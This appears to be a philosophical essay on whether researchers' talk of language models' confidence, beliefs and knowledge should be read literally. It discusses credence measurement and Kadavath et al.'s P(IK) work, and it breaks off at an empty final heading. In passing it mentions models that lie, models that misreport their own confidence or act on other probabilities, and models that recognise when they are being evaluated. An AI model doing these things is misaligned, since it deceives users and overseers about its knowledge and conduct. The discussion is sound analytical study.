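# Should scientists' mental descriptions of language models be read literally?

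## What the question asks and what "literal" means

Machine learning researchers often describe language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in words that people ordinarily use for minds. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of a model that is 75% confident that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* to show how researchers arrive at a model's degree of confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) titled their paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, surveyed 28 large language models (LLMs) to find out which moral beliefs they encode. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence in an answer as "its credence" that the answer is correct.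 Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of confidence.

Such sentences may assign mental states to machines, as "Ahmed is fairly sure" assigns one to Ahmed, or they may be a convenient way of talking about something else, such as the probabilities that a model computes. Which reading is right affects what anyone may conclude from the research. Keeling and Street point out that if talk of a model's confidence is nonsense, researchers must reconsider what they have inferred from it about whether models are honest or understand anything.

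### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is a sequence of tokens. Its output is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. Each number is an output probability, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which the token "be" might get the highest probability.

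To produce text, a program samples a token, which means picking one at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be picked. It then adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. In Keeling and Street's example, the question is "Who directed Fight Club?" The first token sampled may be "David", and the next, with "David" now part of the input, may be "Fincher". Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. If "David" has a probability of 0.9, and "Fincher" has 0.95 once "David" is there, the full name has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. These are probabilities of pieces of text, not directly of claims about who directed a film.

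Developers train such a system in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's numerical weights on a body of text, often trillions of words long, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, they train it further on sample prompts and responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers attribute mental states to models from both stages. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with pretrained models, while Scherrer and colleagues worked only with models that had gone through further training.

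These mechanics alone do not show whether models have beliefs, or what researchers mean when they write that models have them. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for arguing that models only predict tokens and so cannot have anything like beliefs or reasoning. That argument ignores posttraining, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but it does not follow that reproducing is all an animal does.

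### Belief, confidence and knowledge

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it. Most people at a desk, for example, believe that there is a desk in front of them. An attribution is a sentence that assigns a mental state to someone, such as "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown", from the encyclopedia's *Propositional Attitude Reports* (2000). The that-clause gives the proposition. "The model believes that Paris is in France" has the same form.

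Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe a proposition. Many think that a believer must store some representation of the proposition, while others think that a believer need only be disposed to behave as if it were true.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard approach, this person should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. A person can have a high credence in a proposition without believing it. For example, someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still not believe that it will. So "the model is 75% confident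 that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "the model believes that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" are different claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

Mentalists and behaviourists also disagree about what credences are. Mentalists hold that they are real psychological states that help cause behaviour. Behaviourists, whose view is common in economics, hold that they are formal constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the mentalist kind, since they hope to learn from them how a model processes information.

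Knowing something takes more than believing it. The belief must also be true, and it cannot be just a lucky guess. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), William flips a coin and believes, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 of the 100 days for which the forecast was "80% chance of rain". Unlike the other notions here, calibration doesn't require a mind. Even a table of how often it has rained in each month may be well calibrated.

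### Meaning, existence and measurement

Keeling and Street separate three questions about a sentence such as "the model is 75% confident": what the sentence means, whether models have degrees of confidence, and whether researchers' methods detect them.

An example from outside computing shows that the answers are independent. A ghost hunter carries an electrical meter through an old house, sees the needle jump, and announces that there is a ghost in the attic. The announcement is literally about a ghost, not a colourful description of the needle. It is false because there are no ghosts. Even if ghosts existed, the wiring might have made the needle jump.

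Much of the recent doubt about models' credences is about how to measure them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni (2025) which suggests that models cannot report their credences in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability, which imply, for instance, that credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Such failures are a reason to distrust the reported numbers, and perhaps to wonder whether they reflect any credences at all, but not to think that researchers who write "credence" mean something else by it.

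An error theory holds that a whole family of sentences is literal and false. The best-known example is J. L. Mackie's theory of morality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Error-theory and fictionalism*, Mackie held that claims like "It is right to help those in distress" are truth-apt, which means capable of being true or false, but that they are all false because they require objective values and the world contains none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains that A. J. Ayer instead thought "Stealing money is wrong" expresses no proposition, so someone who says it has not claimed anything that could be mistaken. On his view, it is as if the speaker had said "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval.

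Someone who is sure that machines have no minds can therefore accept a literal reading of the attributions, but must then also accept an error theory, on which many published sentences about models are false. Philosophers disagree about whether "false" is the right word. If models have no credences, a sentence about how high a model's credence is may presuppose something that does not exist, and some would call such a sentence neither true nor false. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* avoids the parallel dispute about morality by using the word "untrue".

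An error theory can also apply to people. Philosophers such as Paul Churchland have argued that science will abandon the concept of belief, as it abandoned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. On this view, no human or machine literally believes anything, though people may keep talking about beliefs, as they still talk about the sun going down. An error theory about language models alone is a much weaker claim.

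### Three things "literal" can mean

Someone who calls an attribution literal may mean that the scientist offers it as a claim that is true or false of the model. Keeling and Street use the word in roughly this way. For them, a literal attribution expresses a belief of the scientist's, which can be true or false and purports to describe a fact about the model's credences. "Literal" may also mean that the words keep their ordinary meaning, or that they name the same property in a model as in a human being.

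These usually go together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. Physicists mean it as plain truth when they say that quarks have colour, yet no quark is red, because "colour" here names a kind of charge. An actor playing Hamlet who says "I am dead" uses the words with their ordinary meaning but is not claiming to be dead. A doctor can say in earnest, and in ordinary English, that a child and a diet are both healthy, but the property differs, since the child is in good health and the diet helps to keep the child that way.

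The fullest defence of the demand that mental terms refer to the same property in humans and non-humans comes from work on other sciences. Biologists write that fruit flies and plants make decisions and that neurons have preferences. In *1. The Problem*, a summary of the book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor defends Literalism, the view that these uses are literal and refer to the same thing in humans and non-humans. Figdor thinks the strongest opposing view is that the uses are "literal but not Literal". On that view, biologists who write that a fruit fly decides are asserting something true or false, but "decides" refers to a different and usually lesser capacity in the fly.

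Literalism allows a word to lose some of its everyday associations. Figdor compares psychology today to chemistry when the periodic table gave scientists objective criteria for classifying substances. She expects research to separate what deciding requires from what is particular to how humans decide. A Literalist can therefore say that "decides" names the same property in every case while granting that most speakers picture that property as too human.

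Keeling and Street also think that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the same kind of state as human credences, not a look-alike state (which Keeling and Street call "schmedences"). This claim is stronger than the claim that researchers are trying to state a fact, and it needs its own support.

### Authors and readers

A sentence's meaning can also differ from what its author wants to convey. Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down, and says "I don't believe it." The words mean that he doesn't believe the house has burned down, but he does believe it, since he then calls his insurance company. According to the standard account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge, the remark is not literally true, and Walter uses it to convey how hard the sight is to take in.

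Scientific authors sometimes signal how they mean a word. Scherrer and colleagues put "choose" in quotation marks when they write about a model's choices, but not "moral beliefs" in their title. Readers may understand the words differently. In *NLP Meets the World*, a guide for language-technology researchers who talk to journalists, Wilson (2025) observes that specialists widely use "predict", "read" and "learn" without implying any cognition, while a non-expert may connect all three with thinking or understanding. The field has used "learn" since Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on programs that play checkers. According to research cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), phrases like "the model's reasoning" have led even experts to overestimate AI systems and to pursue questionable lines of work.

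That is a good argument for careful wording, but it is weaker evidence about meaning, since readers can misunderstand a clear sentence. Still, the way people use a word does eventually become its meaning. If everyone in a field writes and reads "predict" without thinking of minds, the word has a technical sense there, even if outsiders understand it differently. Whether "know" and "believe" have also acquired technical senses is a factual question about how researchers use them.

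Criticism of a mental description can be a clue to how the critic reads it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme, discusses a paper called "Language models often know when they are being evaluated". In that paper's experiment, models read transcripts of conversations and judged whether each came from an evaluation, and they did better than chance. *Lessons from a Chimp* treats this as one of many cases in which the findings do not seem to justify the mentalistic language. That complaint makes sense only if "know" is read literally, because the experiment would fully justify the title if "know" meant only "classify better than chance".

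### The rival readings

Figdor considers four interpretations of psychological words in the other sciences. The review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists them as nonsense, metaphor, technical and literal. Further interpretations are possible for language models, partly because a word like "confident" might be shorthand for the probabilities they compute.

| Reading | What "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" comes to |
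|---|---|
| Literal | The model has a credence of 0.75 in that proposition. |
| Shorthand for probabilities | Some piece of text, such as the answer "True", has an output probability of 0.75. |
| Operational definition | The study's procedure gave 75%, and in this study "confident" means nothing beyond that. |
| Technical sense | The model has a different property, which specialists also call "confidence". |
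| Metaphor | Something about the model resembles a person's being fairly sure. |
| Pretence (fictionalism) | In a story in which the model has a mind, it is fairly sure. |
| Intentional stance | Treating the model as a rational agent with that degree of confidence helps to predict its behaviour. |

On the shorthand, operational and technical readings, the scientist makes a true or false claim about the model, but not the claim that it has the mental state the word ordinarily names. On the readings as metaphor and as pretence, the scientist does not claim that the sentence is true as worded. The intentional stance is harder to classify. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who named it, held that having beliefs just is behaving in patterns that this method of prediction captures. If so, an attribution that predicts well enough can be true of a machine for the same reason that it is true of a person.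 Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, concludes that nobody can use the stance to separate human cases from non-human ones.

The same reading need not fit every sentence. Keeling and Street defend the literal reading of statements that attribute confidence to language models "at least in general", but they allow that some scientists may mean some of these statements differently.

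## The case for reading confidence attributions literally

Researchers increasingly report how confident a language model is in an answer alongside the answer itself. Ye and colleagues (2024), whom Keeling and Street quote, argue that researchers who test a model should record its uncertainty as well as its score, because two models may get the same number of answers right and still differ in how uncertain they are. They compare this to two students who tick the same box in an exam when one is sure of the answer and the other is guessing. Keeling and Street's case for taking reports of a model's confidence literally rests on how scientists measure confidence and on what they say they want the measurements for.

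### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it. In Keeling and Street's example, a researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model answers "75%", and the researcher records a credence of 0.75 in the proposition that Fincher directed the film. The model may answer "90%" on another run.

Consistency-based estimation uses that variation. The researcher asks the model "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and counts the answers. If 95 of the answers are "David Fincher", the researcher infers that the model is about 95% confident that Fincher directed the film. If the model names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

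A researcher can also read the output probabilities directly. If the prompt is "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and the token "True" has an output probability of 0.75, the researcher takes the model's credence to be 0.75. Some probability usually goes to tokens other than "True" and "False", so researchers may divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of the two. If "True" has 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the result is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

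All three methods are still in use. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) used them together to track how a model's confidence changes when it receives different kinds of evidence. But the methods can disagree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* compared one method of each type on a model from the Qwen family. The stated confidence levels and the true-or-false probabilities clustered at the extremes, while the counts of repeated answers covered the full range from 0 to 1. Such disagreement bears on whether the methods detect credences, but it doesn't affect Keeling and Street's semantic argument, which concerns only what scientists are trying to detect.

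### The presumption

"The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" looks like a description of the model. Keeling and Street take this as a reason to read it as one, unless there is a better reason not to. They add that scientists support these sentences with experiments, which suggests that the scientists think there is a fact to get right.

But plenty of talk looks descriptive and isn't meant literally. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" has the same grammar as a sentence about a real tenant, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk about what chatbots say and mean as make-believe too. People also sometimes cite evidence for statements they don't mean literally. A financial journalist who writes that the market is nervous may cite an index of price swings. The index is good evidence for a factual claim, that prices are moving a lot, but not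 for the claim that anything is nervous. Similarly, the measurements show that scientists have some fact in mind when they write about a model's confidence, but that fact might not be about a mental state.

Keeling and Street can reply that a metaphor usually doesn't support follow-up questions. Nobody who calls the market nervous goes on to ask whether it is hiding its nerves. Researchers who study confidence in models do ask such questions, including whether a model's stated confidence matches the confidence it really has, and whether low confidence makes it decline to answer. The presumption that such terms are literal is only meant to settle who has to produce the next piece of evidence. A reader who thinks a paper's wording is figurative should be able to point to some sign of it, such as the quotation marks that Scherrer and colleagues put around "choose".

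### Shorthand for the probabilities of tokens

Keeling and Street argue against reading scientists' claims about a model's confidence as non-mental shorthand for the probabilities it computes for tokens. They say this reading would be plausible if scientists only called models confident about which token comes next. "The model is 95% confident that 'Fincher' follows 'David'" could well be a loose way of giving an output probability. But scientists also write that models are confident about arithmetic, medicine and the directors of films, and who directed a film is not a fact about which word follows another.

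Some of the scientists draw this difference themselves. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic problems. They explain that the model's output probabilities represent uncertainty about how to express a claim, not about the claim itself. They point out that someone who thinks a vaccine is likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the string of letters "vaccine". The probability of a particular wording can be much lower than the probability of the claim it expresses. Suppose a model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and gives "David Fincher" a probability of 0.35, "Fincher" 0.3 and "It was David Fincher" 0.2. All three answers name the same man, so their combined probability is 0.85, although none has a probability above 0.35.

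Still, Keeling and Street's reply is too quick. A sentence with a that-clause can be shorthand for a longer sentence about a different subject. "The thermostat thinks it's 18 degrees in here" is a jokey way of saying that the sensor reads 18. Its that-clause is about the room, but the speaker is making a claim about the sensor. "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could likewise abbreviate "given a prompt that asks whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model gives 'True' a probability of 0.75". The longer sentence mentions the film only because the prompt does.

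A better argument against reading "confidence" as shorthand for output probability is that this reading doesn't fit all the measurements. It fits the true-or-false method, and it can be extended to repeated questions, since with plain random sampling the share of each answer approaches its output probability as the number of runs grows. It does not fit stated confidence. A model that answers "75%" may have given the text "75%" a probability of 0.4 or 0.9, but the researcher records its confidence as 75% either way. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 state its confidence without using its output probabilities, and they found that it had not simply learned to express the information in those probabilities in words. Researchers who call the results of all three methods "confidence" therefore can't be using the word as shorthand for the output probability of a particular piece of text.

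### Probabilities over meanings

A more careful shorthand would add up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing. In the made-up example, calling the model 85% confident that Fincher directed the film would mean that the answers naming Fincher have a total probability of 85%. Lin and colleagues mention this method and raise only a practical objection, that a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases and it is hard to say where they end.

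Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, worked out a version that applies to any proposition *p*. The model receives the question "Is it the case that *p*?". One adds up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and calls the total *as*(*p*). One does the same for every way of dissenting and calls that total *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then

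*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Dividing the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent excludes answers that neither assent nor dissent, such as a remark that an AI model cannot address the matter. If assenting answers have a total probability of 0.6, dissenting answers 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

This formula uses only token probabilities to compute a number for propositions on any subject, such as films or vaccines, so Keeling and Street's objection to the simpler shorthand doesn't apply to it. Later in their paper, they discuss the same formula as a possible bridge principle, a rule for inferring a model's credence from its output probabilities, but they don't consider it as an account of what scientists mean by the word.

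The way scientists use such totals suggests that they don't mean the totals themselves when they talk about a model's confidence. Hofweber and colleagues warn that their definition of credence, as the ratio of assent to dissent, will not work for a model that has learned to lie, because such a model would answer contrary to what it believes. If the model's credence were just that ratio, its answers could not be contrary to it. The warning makes sense only if the ratio is supposed to match something else. But they admit that it is unclear what a model's belief would be apart from what its answers reveal, so they are hardly confident that this something else exists.

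*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses separate symbols for the probability that a sampled answer will have a certain meaning, *g*, and the model's credence that an answer with that meaning is correct, *c*. The randomness in *g* comes from sampling, while *c* represents uncertainty about the world. The paper explicitly states the assumption that *g* and *c* are equal, which it calls "sampling faithfulness", and notes that researchers who estimate confidence from repeated answers usually make this assumption without saying so. If "credence" were shorthand for the probability of a meaning, the assumption would be the empty statement that *g* equals *g*.

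The same paper also poses a problem for the literal reading. It introduces *c* as a standard of comparison and does not assume that a coherent set of credences describes the model's actual state. It tests whether the model's behaviour fits any such set, and the fit was often poor. For example, when confidence was measured by counting repeated answers, in 31% of cases the model was less confident about an easier question than about a harder one that included it. So when the paper refers to the model's credence, it may be describing the credence a coherent believer would have in the model's place, and that description can be exact without attributing anything to the model.

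### Useful numbers and honest models

Much of this research aims to help people judge how far to trust a model's answers. Well-calibrated confidence levels serve that purpose whether or not any state of the model underlies them. Scientists who write about a model's confidence might therefore mean only a number that they can elicit from the model and then adjust until it is well calibrated.

Keeling and Street reject this reading because of scientists' stated aims. Kadavath and colleagues hope their work lays the groundwork for training more honest models. Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate in ordinary language everything it represents internally, and that will not misrepresent any internal state. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write that an honest AI system should be accurate, calibrated,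 and honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and ideally about its own internal state.

Honesty and calibration differ when a model is well calibrated only because it has learned to copy the confidence levels of a well-calibrated expert. This model would satisfy someone who wanted only a useful number, but Lin and colleagues write that it could still be dishonest in a certain way. Askell and colleagues similarly say that a model must do more than imitate what a humble and honest expert would say. If something is wrong with the model's number even though it is accurate, the number must fail to match something about the model. Keeling and Street conclude that scientists want it to match the model's own degree of confidence.

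Neither text supports the literal reading as strongly as it seems to. Askell and colleagues' remark about imitation concerns abilities and levels of knowledge. In their example, a model implies that it can book a flight. If it can't, it misleads its user whether or not it has a credence on the subject. They ask the model to be honest about its internal states only "insofar as that information is available to it".

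Keeling and Street quote Lin and colleagues' sentence about the imitating model but leave out its closing parenthesis, which says that the model would not have the same "beliefs" as the person it imitates. Lin and colleagues themselves put "beliefs" in quotation marks, which authors often use to distance themselves from a word. But in the next sentence, Lin and colleagues use no quotation marks when they judge it unlikely that the trained GPT-3 misrepresents its confidence.

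Their training method also fits the idea of a useful number rather well. They sorted arithmetic problems into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and used that success rate as the correct confidence level for every problem of that type. They acknowledge that this method might assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because most multiplications of two-digit numbers are hard for GPT-3. If GPT-3 was sure of this answer, the training did not teach it to say so. Keeling and Street could respond that researchers using a poor method can still be trying to measure GPT-3's confidence, just as a nurse with a bad thermometer is still trying to find out the patient's temperature.

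It is less clear how many scientists share the interest in honesty. Lin and colleagues themselves give a second motive, that calibrated statements help users judge how much to trust a model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* opens with only practical reasons for wanting reliable confidence estimates. A system could use these estimates to decide whether to decline a question or pass it to a stronger model, or to weigh answers in a multi-step process. A researcher with these aims could be satisfied with a number that predicts errors, without asking what it corresponds to inside the model.

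Keeling and Street could reply that the distinction they rely on has become more common since they wrote. *MetaFaith* (2025) separates calibration to the facts from what it calls "faithful calibration", or whether a model's words convey its own uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) also aim for faithful calibration in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, observe that someone can hold badly calibrated beliefs in good faith, while a model can state probabilities other than the ones that govern its decisions.

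The purpose of a measurement does not determine what a word means. A driver who checks the fuel gauge only to decide when to stop still means fuel by "fuel". An engineer who wants confidence scores only to catch errors may likewise use "confidence" in its ordinary sense. But this point also weakens the argument from honesty. Kadavath and colleagues describe a hope for future training, and people can hope to build honest models without thinking that today's models already have credences to be honest about.

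Honesty might not require credences, either. Lin and colleagues' definition of honesty covers whatever a model represents internally. If a model's internal processing gives answers that name Fincher a total probability of 0.85, and the model says it is 85% confident, it would be accurately reporting something about itself, unlike an imitator that happened to say the same. The argument from honesty therefore counts against the view that only the number's usefulness matters, but not against reading "confidence" as shorthand for probabilities over meanings. Evidence against that reading has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from researchers who distinguish the probability of a meaning from the model's credence.

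### Causes of behaviour or summaries of choices

People who agree that "the model has a credence of 0.75" is literally true or false may still disagree about whether a credence is a cause of behaviour, as mentalists hold, or a construct derived from choices, as behaviourists do. The behaviourist idea that Keeling and Street have in mind comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) summarises his theorem.

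Savage started from preferences between acts. An act is a function *f* that assigns an outcome *f*(*s*) to each possible state of the world *s*. A bet on Fincher assigns a prize of $10 to every state in which Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and nothing to the others. Savage showed that a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if there are a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. With a finite number of states, an act's expected utility is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) over all of them. One of the axioms is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are scales for the same temperatures.

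Choices can reveal a credence. Maria can choose between a bet that pays $10 if Fincher directed the film and one that pays $10 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the bet on Fincher when 74 of the balls are red and the bet on the urn when 76 are, so her credence that Fincher directed the film is about 0.75. We can work this out without asking her how sure she feels or looking inside her head. For a behaviourist there is nothing more to discover, because the credence is a way of summarising what she would choose.

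Keeling and Street give two reasons for thinking that scientists who attribute credences to models do not mean to summarize the models' choices. First, scientists would support such a summary with evidence that the model chooses consistently, but they instead cite the confidence levels it states and how often it repeats an answer. Second, a summary of a model's choices would not explain what produced them, and scientists say they want to understand how models work. Lampinen and colleagues (2022), for instance, wrote that a model's probabilities for different answers can give further insight into its processing.

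The remark about evidence was fair in 2024, but some researchers now study models' choices. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has models decide whether to act at a series of thresholds. A model that believes something to degree 0.6 should act when the threshold is 0.5 and not when it is 0.7, so the threshold where it switches reveals its degree of belief, much as Maria's choices revealed hers. The revealed beliefs were fairly close to the stated ones for some recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on. They were further apart for Llama 4 and for Qwen 3.6 without reasoning.

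Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, extended this idea using three sets of 500 cases: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, such as a bet. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case from the answers to one kind of question, then used it to predict the answers to the other kind. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smolin and Wilder interpret the number as a degree of belief. They set aside the question of what belief really is and conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what these models do, which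 a behaviourist could accept.

It is harder to tell how literally Yamin and colleagues mean their claims about models' beliefs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's health, someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the decision. The decisions did carry extra information, though only a little for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues say they want a real account of why an agent acts as it does, which is a mentalist's aim. But passing their tests would show only that some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs could behave just as the model does.

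Other recent work supports the mentalist interpretation more strongly than anything Keeling and Street could cite. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe confidence in humans and animals as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. To test whether language models use such an estimate to decide whether to answer, they gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline, and recorded each model's confidence from its output probabilities and from its own rating. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline. The lower a model's confidence had been in the first round, the more likely it was to decline in the second.

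They also intervened inside one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its average internal activity on 25 questions where it had been confident and 25 where it had not. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence towards the real answers, and another 26% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

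This experiment reveals much about what Kumaran and colleagues mean by "confidence," whatever it shows about Gemma. They tried to raise and lower confidence to see how the model would act, which makes sense only if they take confidence to be a cause of the model's choices rather than a summary of them. They also describe the model's output probabilities and stated ratings as incomplete readings of a richer internal representation, so they cannot be using "internal confidence" as shorthand for either measure.

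### Readings that the argument leaves standing

An argument by elimination can rule out only the alternatives it considers. Keeling and Street consider what they call the two most obvious non-literal readings, and do not discuss metaphor, pretence, operational definition, technical sense or the intentional stance. Their best defence is that their case rests mainly on the presumption that a sentence that looks like a description should be read as one unless there is reason not to. Anyone proposing a non-literal reading then needs evidence for it, beyond showing that it is possible.

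An operational definition can sometimes meet that demand. A paper may define "confidence" by a formula in its methods section and use the word for nothing else. This is harder to defend as a general account, because some papers treat several procedures as estimates of one quantity. If each procedure defined its own kind of confidence, no procedure could get the model's confidence wrong. This problem does not rule out the account, because researchers often compare the procedures by how well the resulting numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, and they could do so without assuming that any of the numbers measures a credence.

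The technical reading holds up best. A scientist might use "confidence" for an internal state that makes a model answer or decline, and that an honest model would report accurately, but think of it as a different kind of state from a person's confidence. Neither the argument from honesty nor Kumaran and colleagues' experiment counts against this reading. Keeling and Street need a further argument that scientists have the human kind of state in mind, and for that they use Ye and colleagues' comparison with the two students in the exam.

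Keeling and Street allow that some attributions are non-literal, and these plausibly include Smolin and Wilder's inferred degree of belief and the idealised credence in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A few such papers do not refute a claim about attributions in general. A critic would have to show that non-literal attributions are common, which would take a survey of how researchers use the word "confidence". But Keeling and Street have no survey either, only quotations from five papers they chose themselves.

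## What "a model knows what it knows" says

People can be confident of something false but can't know it, so the title *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* seems to claim more than that models have well-calibrated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured two probabilities, P(True) and P(IK), in models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The title's meaning depends on how these probabilities relate to knowing.

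### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. Researchers measure it by applying the true-or-false method to an answer the model has just given, such as "George Washington" to the question of who was the first US president. Kadavath and colleagues did this for trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, story completion and programming tasks. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but it was reasonably well calibrated with 20. On short-answer tasks, the models also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the prompt included several of their own attempts at the same question.

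P(True) concerns facts about the world, such as whether Washington was the first president, while P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is meant to concern the model itself. The model predicts P(IK) from the question alone, before proposing any answer. To create the training data, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict these labels. They also tried having the model state its confidence in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

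After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where it was mostly too low. The table gives two scores for the largest model. AUROC is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

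| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on every task except word problems (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The model trained only on trivia did much worse on story completion than a predictor that always outputs 50%, because it gave low scores to nearly everything.

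### How the paper uses "know"

The paper's glossary defines "I know" as the proposition that the model will answer the question correctly when its answers are sampled. On that definition, the title means only that models can mostly predict how often they will be right. This looks like an operational definition, and a reader who has seen the glossary has little reason to feel misled.

But Kadavath and colleagues don't keep to it. In a footnote, they discuss an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a request to name a composite integer (a product of two smaller whole numbers, such as 15) between 1 and 100. Since 74 of the first 100 numbers are composite, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time. They call a P(IK) of 0.75 "somewhat misleading" here. If "I know" just meant "I will answer correctly", 0.75 would be about right and not misleading.

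They also worry that a model might learn how hard each question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer, and they say they want P(IK) to capture real self-knowledge. A model that relied on general difficulty could still predict its own successes, so this worry also makes sense only if knowing what one knows requires more than predicting one's successes.

Their other remarks support both literal and nonliteral readings. They put "know" in quotation marks when discussing future systems that know things humans don't. Elsewhere they omit the quotation marks, writing that a model must know something about its own knowledge if it can say, with good calibration, whether it knows an answer. They seem to use the success rate as a proxy for knowledge, just as a school may count a mark of 60% as knowing the material without assuming that the mark and the knowledge are the same thing.

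### What knowing requires

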